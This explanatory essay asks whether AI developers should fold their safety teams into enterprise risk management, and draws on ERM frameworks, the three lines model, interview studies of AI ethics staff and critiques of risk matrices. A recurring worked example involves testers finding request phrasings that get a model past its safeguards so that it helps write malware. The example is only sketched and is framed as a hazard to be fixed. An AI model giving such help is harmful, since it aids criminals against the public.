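# Does folding AI safety teams into enterprise risk management strengthen or dilute them?

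## What does it mean to fold a safety team into enterprise risk management?

AI safety teams study how an AI developer's models could cause harm and try to prevent it. They test models for dangerous abilities, trace failures to their causes, design safeguards, and advise executives on whether a model is fit for release. Ethics teams do related work on matters such as discrimination and privacy. Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, ranking, treating and reporting risks to the company's objectives, such as lawsuits, supplier problems or a fall in demand. Folding a safety team into ERM means running its work through that process. It can also mean moving its staff into the risk function, which sets risk limits, checks whether the business keeps to them, and is usually led by a chief risk officer (CRO). The move could give safety staff a manager whose success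 does not depend on the next launch, but it could also reduce their objections to a few entries on a long list of business risks.

The question is timely in 2026 because developers are reorganizing their safety teams while their financial and legal positions change. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company also disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks that month, which OpenAI disputes.

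Listings and new laws both give companies reasons to formalize how they handle risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that rating agencies tend to give better ratings to companies with an ERM framework, which lowers their cost of finance. The European Union's AI Act makes risk management mandatory for high-risk uses of AI. When the act was new, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reported that 62% of an expert panel thought organizations were not expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. Some companies were stretching existing functions such as privacy and cybersecurity to cover AI, while others were building new ones. The panel was considering organizations in general. The few companies that develop the most capable models face a more awkward choice, because they already employ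 safety specialists whose work looks little like corporate risk management.

### The ERM cycle

Suppose a developer is about to release a language model, and its testers find that it will help an unskilled user write working malware if the user phrases the request cleverly. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), describes six steps that most ERM frameworks share in some form, and the malware finding would go through all of them.

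The cycle begins with context, which covers what the company is trying to achieve, what customers and regulators expect of it, and how much risk its leaders will accept. The amount of risk they will accept, called the risk appetite, is usually defined broadly. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that an email service should be available for most of the day, and the narrower "risk tolerance" is no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. The developer in the malware case might state in its risk appetite that the model should not give criminals substantial help, and set its tolerance as the share of malicious test requests that the model may fulfil.

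Next comes identification. Staff write up the finding as a scenario, with who might exploit the weakness, how, and what harm would follow, and enter it in a risk register, the running record of the company's known risks. They then score it. They estimate the likelihood of the event and its impact, and multiply the two:

exposure = likelihood × impact

A 10% chance in a given year of an incident costing $40 million has an exposure of $4 million, so it ranks above a 50% chance of losing $2 million, which has an exposure of $1 million. When nobody can estimate the loss in dollars, staff often use grades such as low, moderate and high instead.

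Each entry also needs a risk owner, the person accountable for keeping the risk within limits. In the malware case, this would usually be the executive in charge of the product rather than the tester who found the problem. The owner decides whether to add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, insure against the loss, cancel the release, or accept the risk. The cost of the chosen response goes into the register next to the score.

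The next step is reporting, in which risk staff merge the registers of individual systems and departments, put the scores on a common scale and draw up a risk profile, a ranked list of only the most significant risks. Executives and directors use the profile to set budgets and to tell managers whether to continue, accelerate, reduce, delay or cancel major projects. Staff keep monitoring the risk and then repeat the cycle.

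A tester's finding can hold up a release through ERM, but only indirectly. It has to come through the scoring intact and rank high enough to enter the profile. Decision-makers then have to find it persuasive when they weigh it against everything else that threatens the company's mission, finances and reputation, which Quinn and colleagues say ERM is there to safeguard. Harm to people outside the company counts where the mission covers it, or where the company would lose money or trust because of it. Schuett observed in 2022 that the risk teams of large technology companies dealt mostly with litigation and reputation, and that harm to society was usually not a major concern for them.

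ERM is also more of a process than a department. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association for people who check companies' controls from the inside, defines ERM in its *Statements of Position*, revised in July 2026, as a coordinated set of activities rather than a single function. A team can therefore take part without changing managers. Cybersecurity is the obvious precedent. In the arrangement that Quinn and colleagues describe, security specialists keep their own register and may have their own risk officer, and the enterprise risk officer receives their reports. An AI safety team could do the same. Its position in the company changes only with the further step of moving its staff into the risk function and giving the CRO their reporting line, the chain of superiors who set their tasks, pay and promotion.

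### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual account of where a risk function fits. The business owns its risks, a risk function challenges how the business manages them, and internal audit checks both. The model's origins are obscure. Financial regulators began recommending it after the 2007–2008 crisis, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version in 2013 and revised it in 2020 and 2026.

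In the malware case, the first line is the group that builds and sells the model. Its research lead has to find the weakness, estimate how serious it is and reduce it, perhaps by training the model further on selected data or by offering it only through an interface that the company controls. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They supply expertise that the builders lack, draft the rules for testing before release, and challenge the result, for example by asking whether the simulated attacks were realistic and whether the remaining risk falls within the company's risk appetite. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the builders and the risk staff followed the rules and looks for ways around those rules, but does not remake the release decision. Auditors may also bring in outside experts to attack the model in case both groups missed something. They report their findings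 to the board.

Only the internal auditors are independent of management. The IIA's 2020 text describes second-line staff as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how management decides. A CRO may report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require such an arrangement, but the CRO is still a manager, as Chartered IIA's *New lines* also makes clear. By contrast, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and meets the head of audit without management present.

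The IIA defines the lines as roles rather than positions on an organization chart, and allows one team to fill two of them, so it is hard to say which line a safety team belongs to. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reads the latest revision as still expecting second-line staff to keep enough distance from the business to notice emerging risks. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the new definition of the second line (expertise, support, monitoring and challenge) covers so many people that it is unclear whom it excludes. One example is information security, whose staff run their own controls and also check other people's.

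AI safety staff are in much the same position. Someone who trains a model to refuse malware requests is doing first-line work. If the same person then reports that the refusals fail, they are doing something close to second-line work and also judging their own safeguards. Schuett advises AI companies against giving second-line duties to safety and ethics teams, and observes that such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. That reason is weak on its own, since a company can change what it expects of a team, and Schuett suggests workshops for companies that want to. The better reason seems to be that people would be assessing their own work.

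In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who had heard of the model said their organization followed it. However, Schuett could find no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

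Critics of the model, whom Schuett summarizes, say that second-line staff are too close to the people chasing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realize that they see only what the business chooses to show. The complaint about skill applies especially to an AI developer, where few career risk managers could judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was any good. It is also an argument for the merger, because safety specialists would bring the risk function the knowledge it lacks.

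### Four places to put a safety team

A developer has roughly four options. The table gives the usual arrangement under each, which a company's own rules can alter.

| Placement | Who sets pay and promotion | Who hears an objection | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone unit with its own head, budget and mandate | The unit's head, whose own pay depends on the chief executive | The unit's head, then the chief executive | The chief executive |
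| Inside research or product | The research or product executive | The same executive | The same executive, with no need to tell anyone higher up |
| Inside a risk, legal or compliance function | The CRO or the chief legal or compliance officer | That officer, then the chief executive and, where a direct line exists, a board committee | The chief executive, or the board if the officer takes the matter there |
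| Under the board or outside the company | The board, or an outside employer | The board or one of its committees | The board |

A standalone safety team has the clearest identity, but it depends heavily on the chief executive's support. A chief executive who set up the team can dissolve it, and other executives have little reason to defend its budget.

Safety staff inside research or product teams know the model best and hear of problems soonest. But the executive who hears their objections is often also responsible for the launch date.

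Under a CRO, the safety staff work for someone whose job is to keep the company within its limits, and who may already have an escalation route (a defined way to take an objection past one's own manager). But the CRO also manages many other risks and usually reports to the same chief executive as the head of product.

The last placement gives the most independence but loses the most knowledge. Schuett points out that outside auditors may lack context, may not get to see sensitive research, and typically examine the company at only one moment. Internal audit avoids some of these problems, but the whole safety team could not move there, because the IIA expects auditors not to give assurance on anything they were recently responsible for. People who had built the malware safeguards could not audit them, so the team would have to split, with some members building and others checking.

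None of these placements comes with stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a training run, internal use or a release. A company has to grant that power separately, and could in principle grant it to staff in any row of the table.

### Two moves called integration

"Integration" commonly refers to two different changes, which alter a safety team's reporting line in nearly opposite ways. Moving safety staff into research or product puts them in the first line, under the people whose work they may need to oppose. Moving them into enterprise risk management puts them in the second line, under an executive whose job is to check those people. Discussions probably confuse the two because both end the team's separate existence.

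The best-known reorganizations of safety teams at AI developers have moved them into research. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development". The new arrangement placed that work under a vice president of research and safety and did not involve a chief risk officer. Such cases can suggest what happens when safety staff lose their own chain of command, but they are only indirect evidence of what happens when safety staff gain one through a risk function. The direct evidence comes mainly from other industries, especially banking.

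Where a team sits on the organization chart is also separate from how closely it works with developers day to day, and arguments about integration often switch between the two. Chen's case for the change, as The Next Web reports it, is mostly that safety staff should work with developers early enough to shape decisions, rather than appear as a checkpoint just before launch. Chen could be right about that, and critics could still be right that a team reporting to research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

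Auditors guard their independence more closely than risk officers do, and they have long had to balance it against working closely with the people they audit. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) tells boards that independence does not require complete isolation. A safety team's reporting line doesn't determine how early the team gets involved. A developer could have safety specialists work alongside the training team from the first week while the CRO sets their pay. It could also move them into the research division but not show them the model until it is finished, a few days before release.

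## What makes a safety objection change a decision?

A safety objection changes a decision only if someone sees the hazard, they report it to a person with the power to act, and that person heeds the report. In the malware case, a tester has to find the phrasing that gets past the safeguards, report it even though the launch is close, and convince the product executive to fix the model or hold it back.

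One way to compare places for a safety team is to give each step a probability and multiply:

influence = chance of seeing the hazard × chance of reporting it × chance that decision-makers heed the report

As a hypothetical example, suppose an outside team sees 50% of a model's hazards because it gets access late, but reports 90% of those because nobody on the product side controls its pay. An embedded team sees 90% of the hazards but reports 50% of those, because its manager also wants to launch on time. A third team works alongside the developers but has a separate reporting line, so it sees 90% and reports 80% of those. Decision-makers heed 40% of each team's reports.

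| Invented example | Hazards seen | Share of those reported | Share of reports heeded | Hazards that change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside team | 50% | 90% | 40% | 18% |
| Embedded team | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Embedded team with a separate reporting line | 90% | 80% | 40% | 28.8% |

The outside team sees less and the ordinary embedded team has more reason to keep quiet, so each changes the decision on only 180 of 1,000 hazards. Embedded staff with a separate reporting line change it on 288, or 60% more, because they see as much as the ordinary embedded team and have less reason to keep quiet.

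Ten extra percentage points help most at the weakest step. If decision-makers heeded 50% of the outside team's reports instead of 40%, its total would rise from 18% to 22.5%. If the team reported everything it saw instead of 90%, the total would rise only to 20%. As long as decision-makers heed only 40% of reports, no team in the table can have a total above 40%, however much it sees and reports.

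### What the arithmetic leaves out

The steps affect one another. Developers may show less to a colleague who answers to somebody else, and a product executive may listen less to someone from outside the group. The separate reporting line loses its whole advantage if the share of hazards the team sees falls from 90% to about 56%, or if the share of reports that decision-makers heed falls from 40% to 25%. Either drop would be large but not absurd. Staff who keep losing arguments may also stop raising them, so a low figure at the last step can lower the one before it. A two-week fix is also much easier to accept in the first month of a project than three days before launch.

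False alarms reduce a safety team's credibility, so a team that reports more hazards can get fewer of them fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two teams each examine 100 odd test results, of which 20 are real hazards. A careful team reports 16 of the hazards and 8 harmless results, so two-thirds of its reports are right. A nervous team reports 19 of the hazards and 40 harmless results, so only about a third of its reports are right. If executives act on a team's reports about as often as the team has been right before, the careful team gets about eleven hazards fixed and the nervous team about six.

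Counting hazards also gives them all equal weight. A team could win ten arguments about rude replies, lose one about help with a biological weapon, and still have an excellent score.

### The interview studies and their limits

Nobody has measured the three probabilities at an AI company. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who worked on AI ethics. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at established technology companies with headquarters or large offices in California. All but two were team leaders or other senior staff with some responsibility for ethics. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed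 26 people, mostly engineers and product managers, who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Those interviews took place between February and July 2023.

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies about what had persuaded those companies to take responsible AI more seriously.

Interviews can show how a safety objection fails, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people can't count the hazards they missed and may not know what became of their reports. Ahlawat and colleagues found that participants could talk at length about finding and measuring problems, but often knew little about how product teams then made decisions. The samples probably also leave out some of the worst cases. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure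 agreements or advice from company lawyers.

Successes are hard to see too because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. A researcher who hears about twenty ignored warnings can't know how many other warnings led to a quiet cancellation. None of these interviews can show whether companies with influential ethics teams caused the public less harm.

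The people in these studies worked mostly on fairness, misinformation and similar problems, often in social media or business software. The latest interviews ended in September 2023. Staff who test whether frontier models can help someone build weapons have a different job, and some of them now work under published safety frameworks (a developer's rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need). But many of the pressures the interviewees described come from launch dates and product targets, which frontier developers also have.

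### Seeing the hazard

Ethics staff who were far from the work spent much of their time trying to get closer to it. Product teams often didn't have to tell them about new products, so they depended on personal contacts. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to go round the company looking for products to work on. A product manager in another company said that colleagues sometimes kept release dates secret. Elsewhere, a product group would not let the ethics team test a system through the interface its users would have, so the team had to write scripts to collect the outputs.

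Ethics teams inside product or engineering groups had an easier time. They knew more about upcoming work and could plan their own around the riskiest projects. This supports the direction of the difference between the 90% and 50% in the worked example, but not the exact figures.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is striking because those teams were supposed to advise people like them. In a separate interview, a director said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized that company and his line of business several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

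Even when product teams asked for advice, they often waited until they had trained the model and were about to release it. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because a suggestion could shape the product without delaying it. Mark Chen's argument for moving OpenAI's safety staff into research rests on the same point, which the interviews support.

Working closely with the people they oversee may also give staff authority, according to a study from outside the technology industry. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) observed two groups of professionals who oversaw compliance in university laboratories. Both had formal authority over the researchers but struggled to use it. One group kept its routine, low-status chores and got researchers to comply voluntarily. The other handed the chores to outside contractors and met researchers mainly at annual inspections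 and training sessions. Researchers complained to management about this second group, and it eventually lost its responsibility for the work.

Huising concludes that the chores themselves produced the authority, and doubts that expertise or professional identity explains it. Two groups are limited evidence for that conclusion, and university scientists, unlike AI companies, don't have a product to ship. Still, the finding complicates the view that independence and closeness are a simple trade-off. The chores would have shown staff what was going on in the laboratories, and they also made researchers more willing to listen.

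For an AI developer, the equivalent chores might be running the standard tests before each new version, sorting through failure reports, and helping engineers with their documentation. A risk function that left all this to the developers and only took part in a quarterly review would look a lot like the group that lost its job. A CRO doesn't have to work this way, but corporate risk staff are used to working from other people's reports, and safety specialists who joined them could easily start doing the same.

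### Reporting it

Ethics staff who saw a problem close to launch often had personal reasons to say nothing. Companies judged employees by revenue, user numbers and launches, so anyone who delayed a product hurt their colleagues' results and perhaps their own. One former employee told Ali and colleagues that loudly asking to slow a product down was risky because the normal process had no place for it. Another, who had started his company's ethics work and later left, expected to be the one who found a serious problem around launch and had to blow the whistle, and he saw no protection if he did. Interviewees also said that people from marginalized backgrounds felt this pressure more often, partly because they were more likely to feel they had to speak up.

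Less dramatic pressures had a similar effect. Staff without formal authority depended on goodwill, which they could exhaust. One woman described having to ask engineers for help without asking too often. Others worked closely with product teams that cared about ethics and sometimes gave up on the teams that didn't. That was a sensible use of one person's limited time, but the least careful teams probably got the least scrutiny as a result.

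Ahlawat and colleagues found that some ethics staff narrowed their proposals in advance to what they thought a product team would accept. Anyone who read only the reports would see a high rate of agreement, even though the staff had never raised their hardest objections.

Fear explains only part of the silence. Several participants thought their job was to supply good information, and that product managers should make the final call because they could weigh ethics against usefulness and cost. One applied scientist, though frustrated by the compromises, called this the right way to decide. People who hold this view need a job description that requires them to object, and a separate reporting line would do little for them.

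The reporting line should matter most for pay and promotion. At the meetings of ethics staff that Metcalf and colleagues attended, participants nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews, because without one, people's careers depended on the company's usual targets. Moving ethics staff under a different executive would address part of this problem, since their own reviews would no longer depend on the launch. But the engineers whose cooperation they need would still have the old targets.

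None of these researchers compared staff under a product executive with otherwise similar staff under a separate executive. The gap between 50% and 80% in the worked example is a guess, though a plausible one given how people described the pressure.

### Getting decision-makers to act

In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. This suggests that objections commonly fail at the last step, though 80% isn't the share of recommendations that companies ignored, because an auditor with one rejected proposal out of fifty would count.

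Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could measure problems far more easily than they could get them fixed. Measurement rarely interfered with anyone's work, so they had a fair amount of freedom to do it. Product teams resisted fixes because these took engineers' time and sometimes removed features. One ethics team built a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product on live users, but an employee there said that getting people to act on the measure was a different matter. Another participant, who was helping prepare an important launch, was told that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics staff found.

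Product managers usually made the final decision, though objections could change part of it. Before the release of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it considered the ability to handle them a selling point. After some argument, it kept the feature but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. It is hard to say whether the ethics team was heeded, and a yes-or-no count would hide the compromise.

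Companies also demanded more proof from ethics staff than the staff could supply. A doctoral student who interned at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company's data systems were not set up to produce it, and the default was to leave the activity alone. Such proof is even harder for a safety team to produce when it warns about something that has never happened.

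### Arguments that worked

Legal risk was the strongest argument. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Staff also got results by presenting ethical problems as product defects. A researcher who spoke to Ali and colleagues almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. A public crisis could temporarily give ethics staff unusual power, and some fixes made then outlasted the crisis.

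All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed named fear of bad press as a major motive. Several kept a list of other companies' failures to use in internal arguments. One had heard that outside advisers found it easier to get some things done than employees did, which suggests that outsiders aren't always at a disadvantage. But one company that was working on responsible AI avoided any visible measures because it feared that journalists would find fault with them.

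These results lend some support to putting safety staff in a legal, compliance or risk function, since those functions use arguments that executives already accept. But those arguments cover only some hazards. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fix would hurt the product significantly and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

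Suppose that decision-makers heed 40% of a safety team's reports, and that moving the team into the legal department raises this to 80% for reports that involve a legal risk but lowers it to 10% for the rest. The team then gains influence overall only if more than about 43% of its reports involve a legal risk. Even then, it may lose influence over the hazards that matter most, which may be new, because laws tend to cover harms that have already happened.

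Metcalf and colleagues had a related worry about "risk accounting," in which senior leaders assess an ethical problem by the legal, financial or reputational risk it poses to the company and decide how much risk to accept. They feared it could make companies comfortable with repeated failures, a process sociologists call the normalization of deviance. One of their interviewees observed that, as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering and data science managers toward boards, senior executives and general counsels. These leaders have far more power to stop a product, but they start from the narrower question of the company's own exposure.

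Formal review before release helped in some companies. Product teams had to document risks and submit to an ethics review, as they did for privacy and security. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that senior leaders read these documents closely enough to spot data that seemed too favorable, and that reviewers could require essential changes before launch. Only a small minority of participants in Ali and colleagues' study described such a process, but most of those who did liked it. Because raising objections was part of the routine, it didn't take courage. However, formal procedures did not guarantee that an objection would change the decision. The participant who was told that the product would ship in three months regardless worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

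Good tools also made objections harder to ignore. Ethics teams would build a measure for one product, show that it worked, and add it to the systems every engineer used, so that fairness results appeared next to business results. Something similar seems to happen in finance, where *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) traced the influence of bank risk managers to the tools they made. Owning a test that every release has to go through may give a safety team more influence than another seat on a committee, although a company can also keep measuring a problem without ever fixing it.

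Companies could measure how often they heed their own tests. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting the product updates that cross the limit on a bias measure and win approval anyway. The same count for dangerous abilities would give a developer, or its board, a rough figure for how often a test result fails to change a decision, which would be more useful than most descriptions of how seriously a company takes safety.

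### Structures that change nothing

A company can benefit from having a safety team even if it never listens to the team. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources and improve the organization's chances of survival. But they may interfere with the work, so the organization keeps a gap between its formal structure and its actual practice, which sociologists call decoupling. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who announces a new teaching policy but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

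Decoupling takes two forms. In the first, staff ignore a company policy, such as a rule that every model needs a safety test when half of them go without. In the second, which is harder to spot, staff follow the policy but it does little for the goal. For example, every model is tested and every report goes into the risk register, but no release ever changes. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second form because outcomes are hard to measure and because the pressure for ethics comes from outside, while the company's own purpose is to launch products.

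ERM could make safety objections more or less likely to change decisions. Risk owners and regular reviews make a forgotten warning easier to trace, but the process also produces a lot of paperwork that looks good to outsiders such as rating agencies. A developer that adopted ERM mainly to please them could keep an impressive risk register without changing its release decisions.

Laws don't necessarily close the gap, because companies help decide what the laws mean. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument from American employment discrimination law, and Ahlawat and colleagues apply it to AI. A law sets a vague duty. Managers, lawyers and consultants interpret it in ways the company finds acceptable, and set up offices and procedures to show the company complies. Courts and regulators then treat those offices and procedures as evidence of compliance, and may eventually accept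 them as compliance itself.

Privacy law is a partial precedent. European rules let companies process personal data for their "legitimate interests" but give little guidance on what the phrase covers, so each company's privacy staff make the first judgment. A duty to manage serious AI risks would leave at least as much room for interpretation. If the people who interpret it work in a risk or legal department, they will be under pressure to choose a reading that the company already satisfies.

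Edelman's own research also suggests that formal structures can do some good indirectly. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) report in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* that Edelman and a co-author found that equal opportunity departments did not make workforces more diverse by themselves, but they expanded recruitment programs that did help. Even when an office was created partly for show, its staff had time and a mandate, and some used them to expand recruitment.

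### Does it help to put someone in charge?

Kalev and colleagues provide much firmer evidence on outcomes than the AI interviews do, though on a different problem. They studied 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002, combining the annual reports that employers had to give the federal government on the makeup of their workforce with a survey of when each workplace started and stopped various diversity programs. They could then compare each workplace before and after it appointed diversity staff or began training, allowing for its size, legal history and local labor market, among other things.

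They measured the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group, meaning the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. The table gives the average change in those odds while a program was in place.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear effect | +4% |
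| Diversity training for managers | No clear effect | −7% | No clear effect |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear effect | −8% |

The programs that made a particular person or group responsible did best. Training, which tried to change how all managers thought, did little or nothing. The gains from assigning responsibility were fairly consistent but modest in absolute terms. A diversity committee, for example, raised the share of managers who were black women from about 1.4% to 1.8%. Training and the other weaker programs also worked better in workplaces where someone was in charge.

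Employers who appoint diversity staff may differ from those who don't, and may already be changing. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the differences that stay constant. They also checked whether an event two or three years earlier, such as the threat of a lawsuit, might have led to both the program and the hiring, and their results barely changed. Together, these steps make the evidence reasonably strong for an observational study.

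Outside pressure mattered when it came from a specific review or lawsuit rather than a general duty. Signing a federal contract, which brought an employer under affirmative action rules, did not by itself increase diversity among managers. Gains for white women and black men followed government reviews of an employer's compliance, and gains for all three groups studied followed discrimination lawsuits. This fits what ethics staff said about lawyers and legal risk, and the data here are better.

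These results offer only limited guidance on AI safety. They favor giving the job to a particular person over treating safety as everyone's responsibility. They don't settle whom that person should report to, because the researchers recorded whether a workplace had such staff but not where those staff sat in the organization. Diversity also has an annual count that anyone can check, whereas nobody can count the disasters a safety team prevented, so it will be harder to tell whether the person in charge of safety is achieving anything.

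Later work also weakens the case for specialists who work alone. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, Kalev and Dobbin followed more than 800 firms over more than three decades and found that policies on paper often made things worse. Task forces and mentoring did well, as did recruitment led by ordinary managers. If that applies to AI safety, a CRO who took over safety and let the research managers forget about it would be making a mistake.

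### When the organization keeps changing

Reorganizations can undo progress at all three steps. The intern who told Ali and colleagues about the demand for proof had three bosses in three months. He couldn't get at what earlier staff had learned, which might have kept him from repeating projects the company had already tried. Ethics staff depended on personal relationships to hear about products and get changes made, and each reorganization broke some of those relationships. Any move does this kind of damage, even one to a better place on the organization chart, and the damage will probably be greatest in the first months.

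Job cuts were a larger threat. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had lost their jobs before the study began or lost them after their interviews. At one company, a senior ethics employee lost a full-time job, and coworkers informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work. Product teams that had once cooperated sometimes stopped when money was tight. A safety team might be harder to cut inside a function that the law requires, which is one of the better practical arguments for moving it there.

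Some of the same interviewees had seen their teams' goals shift toward legal compliance and were unhappy with the result. One had worked on making AI systems easier for users to understand. After the team turned to compliance, this person said, it was doing right by the company and the regulators but not by the people who would use the products. Others said that work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control had lost resources. They didn't say the compliance work was useless, and it may well have affected products more than the work it replaced.

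## What happens to a catastrophic risk on a corporate risk register?

Many companies grade each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, and multiply the two grades. Suppose a developer thinks its model might help someone start an epidemic, and gives this risk the lowest likelihood and the highest impact. It scores 1 × 5 = 5. A series of service outages, which is quite likely and would do moderate damage, scores 4 × 3 = 12. If the board's risk profile includes only scores of 10 or more, the directors will see the outages but not the epidemic risk. A worse epidemic would still score 5, because the impact grade can't go any higher.

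### Errors in the scoring

The grades rank risks but don't measure how far apart they are. A likelihood of 4 could be ten times as high as a likelihood of 1, or a thousand times. Suppose a 4 stands for a 50% chance in a given year and a 1 for a 0.1% chance, and the outages would cost $2 million. Their expected cost is then $1 million. If the epidemic would cost $500 million, its expected cost is $500,000, and the register has the two risks in the right order. If it would cost $50 billion, its expected cost is $50 million, fifty times that of the outages, but it still scores 5.

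Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions, although they are popular in fields from highway construction to counterterrorism. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which an ounce of fuel leaks five times an hour in one place and ten pounds leak once a week in another. The small leaks total more than 50 pounds a week, but a matrix from a US military standard can rank the weekly spill as the greater risk. A matrix can therefore exaggerate the risk of the rarer event as well as understate it.

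The errors are worst when likelihood falls as impact rises. A random ranking can then do better than the grid, according to the blog Eight to Late's (2009) account of Cox's proof. On a grid that grades each scale as low below 0.5 and high above it, a risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 ranks as medium because its likelihood is high, though the product of the two is only 0.065. A risk with 0.38 on both scales ranks as low, though its product is about 0.144, more than twice as large. An AI developer's risks probably follow this pattern, since small failures happen every day and catastrophes are rare.

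### Ways to stop a catastrophe dropping down the list

One fix is to send every risk above a certain impact to the board, whatever its likelihood. Someone has to set the threshold in advance, and staff have to imagine events that have never happened. Banks imagine such events in stress tests, which estimate losses under extreme conditions. But Kaplan and Mikes (2012) point out in *Managing Risks* that the worst case in many banks' tests before the financial crisis was that American house prices would stop rising. Very few companies tested for a fall. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing only for kinds of misuse it has already seen. The list sent to the board can also fill up with far-fetched disasters, so experts have to judge which ones deserve the board's time.

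Another fix is a hard limit, which the company agrees not to trade against profit. *Risk Management* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) reproduces the five-point risk appetite scale used by Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company. At level 5, managers choose the option with the highest return and accept that it may fail. At level 1, labelled "sacred", they always choose the lower-risk option and never sacrifice the objective for another. Hydro One plots safety and the environment on the same chart as shareholder return, so its directors have to decide in advance which take priority.

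NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that developers stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. To apply such a limit, a company needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it and someone with the authority to halt development or deployment. The company also has to accept that some of the releases it blocks would have been harmless. If the limit refers only to an undefined "unacceptable risk", executives can reinterpret it as easily as they can adjust a risk score.

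NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, requires projects to reserve more money and time for riskier work. A review board of independent technical experts sets the reserves for each part of a mission. The financial reserve might be 10% to 20% for a simple extension of earlier work, while an entirely new component could need 50% to 75%. JPL has postponed or canceled projects that couldn't afford the reserves. An AI developer could similarly add weeks of testing to the schedule of any model likely to have new abilities. Fixing a safety problem would then use time the company had already set aside, which should make the problem easier to raise close to the model's release.

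### Whose loss goes into the score?

A company could fix all the scoring errors and still leave out most of the harm. The main standards differ on whether to count harm to outsiders:

- **ISO 31000.** This general standard for risk management, from the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as ISO (2018) puts it. The objectives are the organization's own. People whom its decisions affect count as stakeholders, but their losses enter the definition only if avoiding them is one of the objectives.
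- **COSO.** COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a framework sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, gives management responsibility for "managing risk to the entity". It tells boards to check strategy against the company's mission and values, which could include protecting the public.
- **NIST's AI framework.** It explicitly counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. But it leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, and recommends building AI risk into ERM.

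A company can therefore follow NIST in listing a possible public disaster and then judge it by what it would cost the company. ISO is working on a third edition of its standard, and NIST is revising its framework. According to a note added to the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions alone would not remove the principle that harm to the public counts.

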